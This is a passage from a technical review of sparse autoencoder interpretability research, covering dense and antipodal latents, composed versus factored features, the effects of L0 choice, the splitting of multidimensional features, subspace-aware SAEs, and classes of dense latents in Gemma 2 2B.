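Dorrell states that the antipodal pairs of dense latents disappear under AbsoluteTopK, and credits this finding to Sun and colleagues. But their paper describes experiments only with TopK and JumpReLU, so the evidence for this claim is unclear. The claim does follow from the theory, since an opposite latent adds nothing to a signed code.

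Nelson and colleagues write that AbsTopK effectively doubles the capacity of a dictionary with the same number of parameters. The gain depends on how many latents use both signs. If a share $p$ of the features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary can have $1 - p/2$ times as many latents, which is half as many only if every feature is in such a pair. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with separate thresholds for positive and negative values on two language models. The share of latents that used both signs substantially ranged from 3.9% to 76.7%, depending on the model, the place in the network and the width of the SAE.

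A latent can use both signs without representing one variable with two ends. In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues rarely found a nameable opposition between the two sides. Superposition may explain this, because two rare, unrelated features can point in opposite directions along the same dimension. A non-negative code gives each feature its own latent, whereas a signed code may merge them. Signed codes therefore suit dense variables but can make sparse features harder to interpret. Even so, in the same study a single signed latent could push the model's behaviour in both directions, while a pair of "opposite" non-negative latents could not.

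### Are opposite latents a training failure?

In 2024, Gao and colleagues had offered a different explanation for opposite latents. They examined the densest latents of several SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and often found opposite directions among the top ten. One latent that always seemed to have an opposite was active on about 30% of tokens and was strongest at the first position of a text. Another was active on about 20% and responded most strongly to repetitive text. In each pair, the less dense latent appeared uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that such pairs result from failed optimisation, and that the less dense latent cancels false activations of the denser one.

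The two explanations differ in when the latents fire. Cancellation requires both to be active on the same token, whereas in an optimal pair only one is active at a time. If two cancelling latents have coefficients of 5 and 2, their sum along the line is 3, which the SAE could also produce with coefficients of 3 and 0. Cancelling raises the L1 penalty from 3 to 7, and under TopK it uses an extra one of the $k$ active latents.

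*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that most dense latents have an opposite partner that never fires when they do. This is strong evidence against cancellation as the general explanation, though it does not rule out cancellation in the SAEs that Gao and colleagues examined. Later measurements by Sun and colleagues also link high density to having an opposite partner.

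The two densest latents in the GPT-2 study look like two halves of one variable. One is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more strongly the later a token appears in the text. The other is active on about 35% and fires more strongly towards the beginning, excluding the first position. Gao and colleagues suspected that TopK suppresses the smaller values of both, which would explain why the frequencies add up to only 75%. But they do not list these two among the latents with opposite directions.

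An optimal pair can include a latent that doesn't correspond to any feature of the network. At the first position, the latent described above is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. Its values on other tokens are much smaller, and Gao and colleagues suspect that they are interference. If the readout along this direction is scattered around zero on most tokens, the median lies within the scatter, and an optimal pair encodes the scatter on both sides of the median. The opposite latent would then lower the SAE's loss by encoding scatter.

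### What happens on other data

The median, and with it the best dictionary, depends on the training data. Dorrell tested how far a dictionary remains optimal elsewhere, using a condition that every pair of latents in an optimal dictionary must meet. Take latents A and B with cosine similarity $\cos\theta$. On at least one token where A is inactive, B's coefficient must reach a certain multiple of its overall average $\bar{f}_B$:

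$$\max_{f_A = 0} f_B \;\geq\; (1 - \cos\theta)\,\bar{f}_B$$

If B fires only when A does, the left side is zero, so the condition fails unless the two directions are identical. When it fails, the SAE could tilt B's direction slightly towards A's and lower A's coefficient wherever B is active. The reconstruction would stay the same, and A's coefficient would fall by more than B's would rise.

The test used an SAE with 24,576 latents and an L1 penalty, trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The training text was OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. Across about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, roughly 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. There were also no violations on English Wikipedia, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

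In the French and German cases, latent A responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé" or "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia it activates widely, including whenever a certain grammatical latent for words such as "as" and "like" is active. On OpenWebText, such grammatical latents almost always fire without latent A. For one of them, latent A was inactive on 2,115 of 2,129 activations. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces fires on indentation, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches in English text fires only when the stray-space latent does.

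Dorrell also applied the same SAE to other layers of GPT-2 small, with the OpenWebText tokens unchanged:

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Pairs that violate the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Most of the violations at layer 6 involve one latent that becomes dense. At layer 8, it fires on 6% to 38% of tokens at the first 40 positions of a text and almost never later. At layer 6, it fires on all tokens at those positions, so every other latent that fires only early in a text fires only when this one does. At layer 10, another latent goes from firing on 1–3% of tokens to firing on 84–99%.

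Passing this test is weak evidence that a dictionary is optimal, because a single token with B active and A inactive can be enough to pass. A stricter version compares one latent with up to 100 others at once. There were no violations on OpenWebText, French or German, but on code there were violations for 2 of the 25 latents tested. Dorrell also found that existing latents could usefully absorb part of the reconstruction error on code, but not on French or German. The problem on French text is therefore which latents fire together, while on code the SAE also leaves out structure that it could usefully encode.

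On French text, the "foreign word" latent resembles the feature that is on 80% of the time. By the median argument, an SAE trained on French would set its constant to represent French and use a latent for the exceptions. The SAE trained on English web pages keeps the constant it learned from English, so it must use the latent to add the same contribution on token after token.

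## Which features does an SAE find when many are active together?

An SAE has few ways to represent a single dense variable, because all of the variable's latents have to lie along one line. When several features are active at once, an SAE can also merge them into one latent, which can give a sparser code than a separate latent for each feature.

Suppose a network represents a coloured shape by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape. A factored dictionary has one direction per colour and one per shape, so a red square needs two coefficients. A composed dictionary has one direction per combination, such as "red square" or "blue circle", so a red square needs only one. With $k$ colours and $k$ shapes active, the factored code uses $2k$ coefficients. A composed code with an active latent for every pair of a colour and a shape uses $k^2$:

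| Features active in each factor ($k$) | Factored code ($2k$) | Composed code ($k^2$) | Sparser code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Composed |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | Factored |

An SAE that minimises the number of active latents will learn whichever features need the fewest active latents. It cannot take into account how the network uses the features, because its loss depends only on the activation vectors. If two networks produced identical activation vectors, training would give both the same SAE, even if the later layers of one read colour and shape separately and those of the other had circuits specifically for red squares.

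The count of $k^2$ applies to an encoder that checks each pair separately. When red, blue, square and circle are all present, such an encoder activates the latents for all four combinations. But two latents are enough to reconstruct the whole vector, either "red square" and "blue circle" or "red circle" and "blue square".

An L1 penalty depends on the total size of the coefficients rather than their number. If the features are orthogonal and each has the value 1, the coefficients add up to $2k$ in the factored code and $\sqrt{2}\,k$ in the composed code, whether the composed code uses $k$ latents or spreads the same activity over $k^2$. The penalty therefore favours the composed code at every $k$, provided the SAE has enough latents. For 20 colours and 20 shapes, a composed dictionary needs 400 directions, compared with 40 for a factored one.

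### Early evidence from toy models

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that an SAE can use latents for common combinations of features instead of for rare features. In Till's example, features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, feature 3 is rare, and the SAE has three latents. The SAE can use one latent for each feature, or it can use the three for feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and the two together, leaving out feature 3.

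The option with the lower loss depends on how often the features occur. With orthogonal features of value 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$ in the L1 loss given earlier, the combined latent lowers the loss by 0.056 whenever features 1 and 2 occur together, and leaving out feature 3 raises it by 0.90 whenever feature 3 occurs. The SAE has a lower average loss without feature 3 if features 1 and 2 occur together more than about 16 times as often as feature 3 occurs.

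Till proposed a further penalty on the cosine similarity between latents' directions, since combinations that share a feature have similar directions. A reader tried a version of it on a one-layer language model, and the SAE's reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. This shows that the penalty does little harm to reconstruction, but not that the resulting latents are closer to the network's features.

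A few weeks later, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on two pairs of features, with one feature from each pair active on every input. The toy network stored the four features in two dimensions, with each pair on its own line and the two features in a pair pointing in opposite directions.

The SAEs mostly learned the four combinations, even across 100-fold ranges of both the learning rate and the L1 penalty. When 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, more SAEs found the true features, but many still did not. Till's penalty did not help. The four combinations point along the diagonals between the four features, so the two sets of directions have the same cosine similarities.

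This case is unusually favourable to composed latents because it has only as many combinations as features. Two sets of ten features would have 20 features, each present on 10% of inputs, but 100 combinations, each present on 1%. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features when the sets are large, but they left testing this to future work.

SAEs for language models also show signs of composition. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), earlier work found that a sparse mixture of more basic "meta-latents" can often approximate a single latent.

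### Can activations alone identify the network's features?

An Apollo Research essay argues that methods which decompose one layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations rather than features of the model. One of its examples is a set of coloured shapes like the one above, and it argues that a different sparsity penalty probably wouldn't fix the problem. A method could be designed to favour the factored form, but choosing that design would require knowing in advance how the network uses the activations.

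The essay makes a similar argument about a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents might divide the curve into 500 short segments, with only a few latents active at a time. The network might instead use 100 directions, spaced more coarsely along most of the curve but more finely at a few crucial places. Both codes are sparse and describe the same curve, but most of their directions would differ. The essay reports that SAEs on the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small find a set of latents like this for a token's position in the text.

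Some structure in the activations may play no part in the network's computation. For example, ten neurons might together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer might use only one weighted sum of them. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space then affects the next layer, and the activations alone don't identify it. A reader showed that the gradients of the output with respect to the activations reveal this direction. The reply was that gradients contain information about later layers, which the activations lack.

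The comparison of $2k$ with $k^2$ comes from the discussion below the essay. One reader thought that SAEs do something more complicated than just find combinations. An author agreed and gave the count as a counterexample, but added that the network might still use the combinations, because it need not use the sparser code.

Another reader doubted that the mismatch does much harm. They argued that the concepts remain accessible, because if we know the latents for red squares and red circles, we can add their effects on the next layer to get the effect of red. The author replied that the same argument would apply to individual neurons, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the features from later computations.

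Others suggested changing the activations along a latent's direction to see whether the output responds as expected. This test can expose a direction that the network doesn't use, but a direction close to one it does use would also pass. The paper acknowledges that its argument is suggestive rather than decisive.

### When a factored dictionary is the efficient one

Composed latents are efficient only if many combinations of features never occur in the inputs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider activation vectors that are exact sums of at most $K$ out of $M$ features. They assume that every group of $K$ features occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths, and that no small group of directions in a dictionary comes close to cancelling out. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations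 with fewer than $K$ active directions per input, and that a dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ on some inputs.

Their example is a person who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. That would take a second word that removes the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" then work better.

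The coloured shapes with $k = 1$ do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because red and blue never occur together. An always-on feature also violates the assumptions, because every group of active features includes it. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover the densest features.

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features found with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. This is good evidence that many latents do not depend on the SAE's size. The matches do not show which features later computations use, and a common combination of features could also recur at every size.

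Peng and colleagues also prove that an SAE too small to represent every feature still approximately recovers the most common ones, if the data is varied enough. They assume that the SAE's limit on active latents equals $K$.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied what happens when the limit on active latents is too low or too high. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on activations generated from known features along orthogonal directions. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can differ between inputs, and L0, the average number per input, can be a fraction.

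The first toy model had five features, each active on 40% of inputs, which gives a true L0 of 2. One feature, $f_0$, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. When the L0 was 1.8, training started at the correct solution but moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component along $f_0$. These components were negative when the correlations were negative, and the latents did not mix features when there was no correlation.

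The second toy model had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The features' base frequencies ranged from 34.5% down to 5%, so 41 of them would count as dense by the usual 10% threshold. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct.

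At an L0 of 5, the incorrect dictionary also had a lower reconstruction error (a mean squared error of 2.73) than an SAE given the true directions (4.88). Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and such a plot would lead them to reject the true dictionary.

An example with two features and one latent active at a time shows why mixing reduces the error. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and both have the value 1 when present. With the true directions, feature 2 is always missing from the reconstruction, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent combines features 1 and 2 in the ratio 3 to 2, the error falls to 0.154. If the second latent can change too, the error can reach zero with a composed code, in which one latent represents feature 1 and the other represents the combination.

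Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs without biases. Suppose latent $i$ is active on some inputs where feature $j$ is present but its latent misses the cut, and call these inputs $A$. Tilting the direction of latent $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$ changes the expected error $\mathcal{L}$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

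where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the two features' values. On all other inputs, the tilt adds an error proportional only to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always helps, and training moves away from the true dictionary.

This proof requires only that the two features sometimes occur together, yet the experiment without correlations produced no mixing. The constant $b$ may explain the difference. An SAE with such a constant can use it to represent a missing feature's average value. Then only the part of the missing feature that other features predict is left to mix into their latents.

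Starting training with an L0 that is too high is safer than starting with one that is too low. The SAE learned the right features when L0 fell from 20 to the correct value of 11, but many latents remained wrong when L0 rose from 2 to 11.

Without known features, researchers need another sign that L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between the directions of an SAE with $h$ latents:

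$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

If two latents contain the same extra feature, their directions become more similar. For example, if the features are orthogonal and a dense one makes up a component of 0.3 in each latent's direction, any two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.09. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. In the toy models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

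The results for language models are less clear. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on more than 100 tests of whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept. At layer 12, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

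There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750, the layer 12 readouts were more tightly concentrated around zero than at 200, but a separate group had large values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. They consider the measure better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one.

### Dense features use up the L0 budget

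Mean L0 is the sum of all latents' activation frequencies, so dense features take up a much larger share of it than their number suggests. Suppose a network has 40 independent variables with a value on every token, and 160 sparse features active on an average token. If an antipodal pair of latents covers each dense variable, one latent from each pair is active on nearly every token. An SAE with an L0 of 200 can represent all the dense variables and active sparse features, but one with an L0 of 70 has only 30 active latents left for the 160 sparse features. Under TopK, the dense variables take up these 40 active latents whenever they have the larger pre-activations.

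The SAE can also use fewer active latents by having none for a dense feature. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a 2025 forerunner of the paper, describes a toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, in which the most frequent feature was positively correlated with all the others. An SAE with an L0 of 4 had no separate latent for this feature and mixed it into the latents for all the other features. Its mean squared error was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0.

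A low L0 can therefore hide a dense feature. A search for frequently active latents would not find the feature, because its contribution is spread over the directions of sparse latents. This is possible only to the extent that the sparse features predict the dense one. If a dense variable is independent of the sparse features, the SAE must represent it with separate latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

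In the same toy model, an SAE trained to minimize a weighted sum of two reconstruction errors, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0, also recovered the true features once the weight was large enough. In practice, the right weight would be unknown too.

### Why a multidimensional feature breaks into many latents

The experiments on L0 assume that each feature has one direction. An SAE can split a feature that needs several dimensions into many latents, even if the SAE has room for a complete set of axes.

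Take a feature whose values lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, one for each half of the two axes, can reconstruct every point. Their coefficients are $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$, which add up to 1.27 on average. As with the rays described earlier, more latents lower this sum. With $N$ evenly spaced latents and only the two nearest active, the average sum is $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$:

| Latents on the circle | Average sum of coefficients | Share of the circle on which each latent is active |
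|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 25% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 8% |

As the dictionary grows, the latents for a circular feature change from dense to sparse, even if the feature is present on every token, because the latents tile the circle and each covers a smaller part of it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this tiling in SAEs trained on a circle, where each additional latent lowered the loss slightly.

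These small gains can leave rare features without latents. Michaud and colleagues treat training as dividing the available latents among features. An on-off feature needs one latent and doesn't benefit from more. For a common multidimensional feature, each additional latent may reduce the loss by more than a first latent for a very rare feature would. In one simulation, where the most common feature was multidimensional and all the others were on-off, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

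It is not known whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points in the experiments also varied in their distance from zero, the loss stopped falling after relatively few latents. The encoder may be the reason, because a latent with a fixed threshold cannot represent the same narrow range of angles at every distance. For example, a latent that responds within 15° of its direction at radius 1 needs a threshold of 0.97. With that threshold, it responds within 61° at radius 2 and never responds at radius 0.5.

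### The theorems behind Subspace-Aware SAEs

A tight limit on active latents causes splitting even without an L1 penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature in a $d$-dimensional subspace whose vectors have length $t$ and point in a sufficiently wide range of directions. If at most $k < d$ latents may be active for it, the number of latents $N$ needed to keep every error below $\varepsilon$ satisfies

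$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

for small $\varepsilon$, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a ten-dimensional feature, reducing the error tenfold multiplies this bound by a billion if $k = 1$, by 10,000 if $k = 2$ and by 10 if $k = 5$. At $k = 10$, ten latents along orthogonal axes are enough for exact reconstruction if coefficients can have either sign.

Here $k$ is the part of L0 available for this one feature. The fifty attributes in the animal example need fifty active latents for an exact description, and with only 25 the bound grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Dense subspaces are most vulnerable to this problem because they need a share of the active latents on every token.

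A second theorem covers the L1 penalty when $k$ is large enough. Dalili and Mahdavi halve the squared error in the loss, so the best coefficients on a set of orthogonal axes are each too small by $\lambda$. If all $d$ coefficients are active, the remaining error has size $\lambda$ along every axis. A new direction at equal angles to all the axes has a readout of $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ from this error, if its signs match those of the error. The penalty is only $\lambda$ per unit of the new coefficient, so using a small amount of the new direction lowers the loss. The theorem extends this to any direction in the subspace that is not one of the axes, provided $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$.

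The theorem applies to ideal coefficients under an L1 penalty. It does not show that TopK training must split a feature, although an experiment on artificial data gave a similar result. When the L0 of a TopK SAE fell from 64 to 32, the number of latents that made up 90% of the activity in a 16-dimensional feature's subspace rose from 32 to 647. For a four-dimensional feature, the number stayed near 8.

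### Sparsity over groups

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), counts active groups of latents instead of individual latents. For group $g$, the encoder computes a vector of $r$ numbers, $p_g = E_g x$. The SASA keeps the $s$ groups with the longest vectors and sets the others to zero. Within an active group, all $r$ coefficients can be non-zero and can have either sign, so a dense variable needs no antipodal pair. The loss is

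$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_g \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_*$$

where the columns of $D_g$ are the group's directions. The second term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along its different dimensions. It reduces the number of dimensions that a group uses if the feature needs fewer than $r$.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere uses one group, whose directions span exactly the feature's subspace. The proof assumes one active group and a small enough $\lambda$. It does not cover several features at once, where the encoder also has to select the right groups.

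They compared a SASA with three types of ordinary SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. All had 24,576 directions and 120 active coefficients per token. The SASA's directions formed 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption of concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
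| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the main latents for a feature, such as "starts with S", are weak or inactive on some inputs because other latents represent the feature on those inputs. The concept families include weekdays, countries and colours. To identify a member of a family, such as Tuesday, a classifier could use either one group of six coefficients or up to six ordinary latents, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

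Family absorption scores are harder to compare because they count a whole SASA group as one unit but each ordinary latent separately. With groups of two, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the best ordinary SAE. Mean first-letter absorption, which Dalili and Mahdavi measured on individual coefficients for every model, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Most of SASA's advantage on families therefore depends on wide groups, but much of its advantage on first letters remains with groups of two.

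Groups of six would still split a 50-dimensional dense family into at least nine parts. If the family were always active, those parts would take up at least nine of the 20 active groups on every token.

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the language model Mistral 7B uses the subspaces that SASA groups identify. In prompts where a month was likely to come next, removing the component in the month group's subspace reduced the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. In other prompts, adding a vector from the subspace raised this probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, whereas control vectors raised it to at most 8.3%. Weekdays gave similar results. The subspace therefore affects whether the model writes a month. The experiment does not show which directions within the subspace different circuits use. Dalili and Mahdavi also often have to interpret those directions by hand.

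## Are the dense latents of real SAEs features of the network, and what do they carry?

Dense latents could reflect dense variables in the network or be a by-product of training the SAE. The SAE's settings can produce some of them. With a large $k$, a TopK SAE can reach a low error by learning the $k$ directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis does. Gao and colleagues looked for such solutions on GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, by measuring the average frequency of the 768 densest latents. The solutions appeared from about $k = 256$ and were clearest at $k = 512$, where dictionary size affected the reconstruction error much less and the latents seemed harder to interpret.

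Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, far from that range, yet they contain dense latents too.

### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents come from the activations or from the training. They trained a TopK SAE on activation vectors from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, using a billion tokens of web text. Then they removed the subspace that its dense latents span from every activation vector. With $q_i$ for orthonormal directions that span this subspace, the new vectors are

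$$x' = x - \sum_i (q_i \cdot x)\, q_i$$

They trained a second SAE on these vectors. For comparison, they trained a third after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. They did this at widths of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both widths, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had hardly any dense latents, while the SAE trained without the sparse latents' subspace still had many. The latents' frequencies add up to $k$ in all three SAEs, so removing the dense subspace shifted activity from dense latents to sparse ones. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the SAE trained without the dense subspace should have learned new ones.

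Longer training does not remove dense latents either. Their number stayed level after roughly the first 100,000 training steps.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, also found no new dense latents after removing the subspace. According to an online summary of the published version, Sun and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 and got the same result.

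The experiment shows that the density is a property of the activations, but a dense direction in the activations need not be a variable of the network. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features. Suppose 50 independent features, each active on 0.5% of tokens, have directions with a component in common. On about 22% of tokens, at least one of the 50 is active, so a latent for the common component is dense even though each feature is sparse. Removing that latent's direction from the activations removes the common component, so a new SAE cannot learn a latent for it. The experiment would therefore give the same result for a sum of sparse features as for a dense variable.

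It also does not show whether later computations use the subspace. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and observe the model's output.

### Measuring antipodal pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points the opposite way, as the theory for non-negative coefficients predicts. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. With $e_i$ for a latent's encoder direction, $d_i$ for its decoder direction and $\text{sim}$ for cosine similarity, the score is

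$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \text{sim}(e_i, e_j)\,\cdot\,\text{sim}(d_i, d_j)$$

If a latent has a partner with cosine similarities of −0.95 in both the encoder and the decoder, its score is the product of the two, 0.90. Two copies of the same latent would also score high, because two positive similarities also have a positive product. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found scores close to 1 only where both similarities were close to −1.

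The score rose strongly with activation frequency, and most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend held in a TopK SAE on GPT-2, a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and a JumpReLU SAE on layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B. According to the summary of the published version, the pairs vanish when the SAE allows negative coefficients, which supports what Dorrell wrote about signed codes.

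Pairing makes the dense subspace smaller than the number of dense latents suggests. If the 105 or so dense latents in the last layer's SAE all came in pairs, they would span only about 52 of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

### Six classes of dense latents

To find out what dense latents carry, Sun and colleagues turned to Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. They used the SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and sorted the dense latents into six classes with automated tests:

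| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the readout and the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Share of changed continuations that change in the intended direction under steering | Above 75% |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction's length in ten directions that barely affect the output | Above 0.2 |
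| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens with the same first character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well a token's word class predicts whether the latent fires | Above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity to the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

The position test used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. One latent in layer 5 responds to the beginnings of sentences, especially sentences that introduce a topic. Another tracks the beginnings of paragraphs. It did not respond to newlines that the researchers had inserted only for formatting, so it appears to follow real paragraph breaks. Sun and colleagues find it natural for position to be dense because it is relevant to every prediction. Predicting a full stop, for example, requires tracking how far the sentence has run. The evidence for this class is correlational, as the researchers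 did not test the effect of changing the position readouts.

### Directions that follow the topic

The context-binding latents, mostly in the middle layers, fire on long unbroken stretches of text. A latent that fired at random on 30% of tokens would have an average run of only 1.4 tokens. Each context-binding latent responds to different content in different texts. In one text, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its antipodal partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference.

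Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering, or adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B the first part of a text, at least 400 tokens long, and noted the passages where each latent in a pair fired. The model then continued the text once without steering and once with it. To steer, they removed the pair's component from the activations and added one latent's direction at twice its strength in that text. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation was more like the passages where one latent fired, more like its partner's, or unclear.

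A pair's score is the share of verdict changes under steering that went in the intended direction. If steering only added randomness, this share would be about half. It was 76.5% for one pair in layer 12 and 81.5% for one in layer 13, so these directions do influence what the model writes.

The labels worked only within a single text. Sun and colleagues report that, for the eleven highest-scoring pairs, the judge answered "unclear" 2.4% to 5.1% of the time when it compared continuations with passages from the same text, and 53% to 80% of the time when the passages came from other texts.

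Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a register, which stores whichever idea is current. Its meaning would then change with the text, whereas most work on SAEs assumes that a direction has one meaning everywhere. But they can't rule out that the direction stands for a single abstract property that is hard to put into words. Gemini's explanations of one of these latents fit either reading. When it saw five examples from one text, it gave explanations such as mentions of a particular rock band. When the five examples came from different texts, it gave explanations such as lists of related items. Vocabulary may also explain part of the contrast in the steering test, since a continuation shares more words with passages from its own text than with passages from others.

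### A direction that controls confidence

The nullspace class provides the clearest case of a network using a dense latent's direction. The unembedding matrix turns the model's final activation vector into a score for each vocabulary token. Some directions hardly affect these scores, although the residual stream has large components along them. In a second workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025), Stolfo, Wu and Sachan had already linked dense latents to the subspace these directions span.

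Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect on the scores, $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$, and computed how much of a latent's encoder direction $e$ lies in the subspace they span:

$$\alpha_{10} = \frac{1}{\lVert e \rVert}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10} (u_j \cdot e)^2}$$

In the SAE for layer 25, only 0.4% of latents, or about 66, had a value above 0.2. Three quarters of these were dense, and they made up 40% of all dense latents in that SAE. The cut-off is fairly generous, because a latent at 0.2 has only 4% of its encoder direction's squared length in the subspace. That is still about nine times the 0.4% expected of a random direction.

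A component of the activation vector that barely affects the scores directly can still change how confident the prediction is, because RMSNorm rescales the vector to a standard length before the unembedding. Suppose a vector has a component of 3 that affects the scores and a component of 4, at right angles to it, that does not. The vector's length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the useful component to 0.6. Without the other component, the useful one would be 1 after rescaling. The scores would then be further apart, and the model would put more probability on the highest-scoring tokens. This would lower the prediction's entropy, which measures how spread out the probability is.

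For one latent at a time, Sun and colleagues replaced the component along its direction with a constant and measured the change in the entropy of the model's predictions. Some nullspace latents, notably latent 14325, had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing the information along latent 14325's direction lowered the entropy. This effect became much smaller when the researchers held RMSNorm's scaling factor fixed, as expected if the direction affects entropy through rescaling. The combined activation of this latent and its antipodal partner also correlated strongly with the entropy.

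Other latents in the same class had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them carry a signal for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

### First letters, word classes and the direction of greatest variance

In the last layer, some dense latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a certain letter. One for R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. These latents relate to the first letter of the next token, whereas earlier work on first letters in SAEs looked at the current token. The test found 114 alphabet latents in layer 25, but only the 21 mentioned earlier are dense. Many of the others are narrower, such as one that favours "br" and one that favours "sl", each of which fires on 0.6% of tokens.

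Sun and colleagues identified this class from the weights alone, by multiplying each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix. This is good evidence that the latents' directions affect the model's output, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after this layer. But the network may not treat each letter as a unit. The SAE could have produced the mixture of broad and narrow latents by splitting one larger structure according to how common the letter combinations are.

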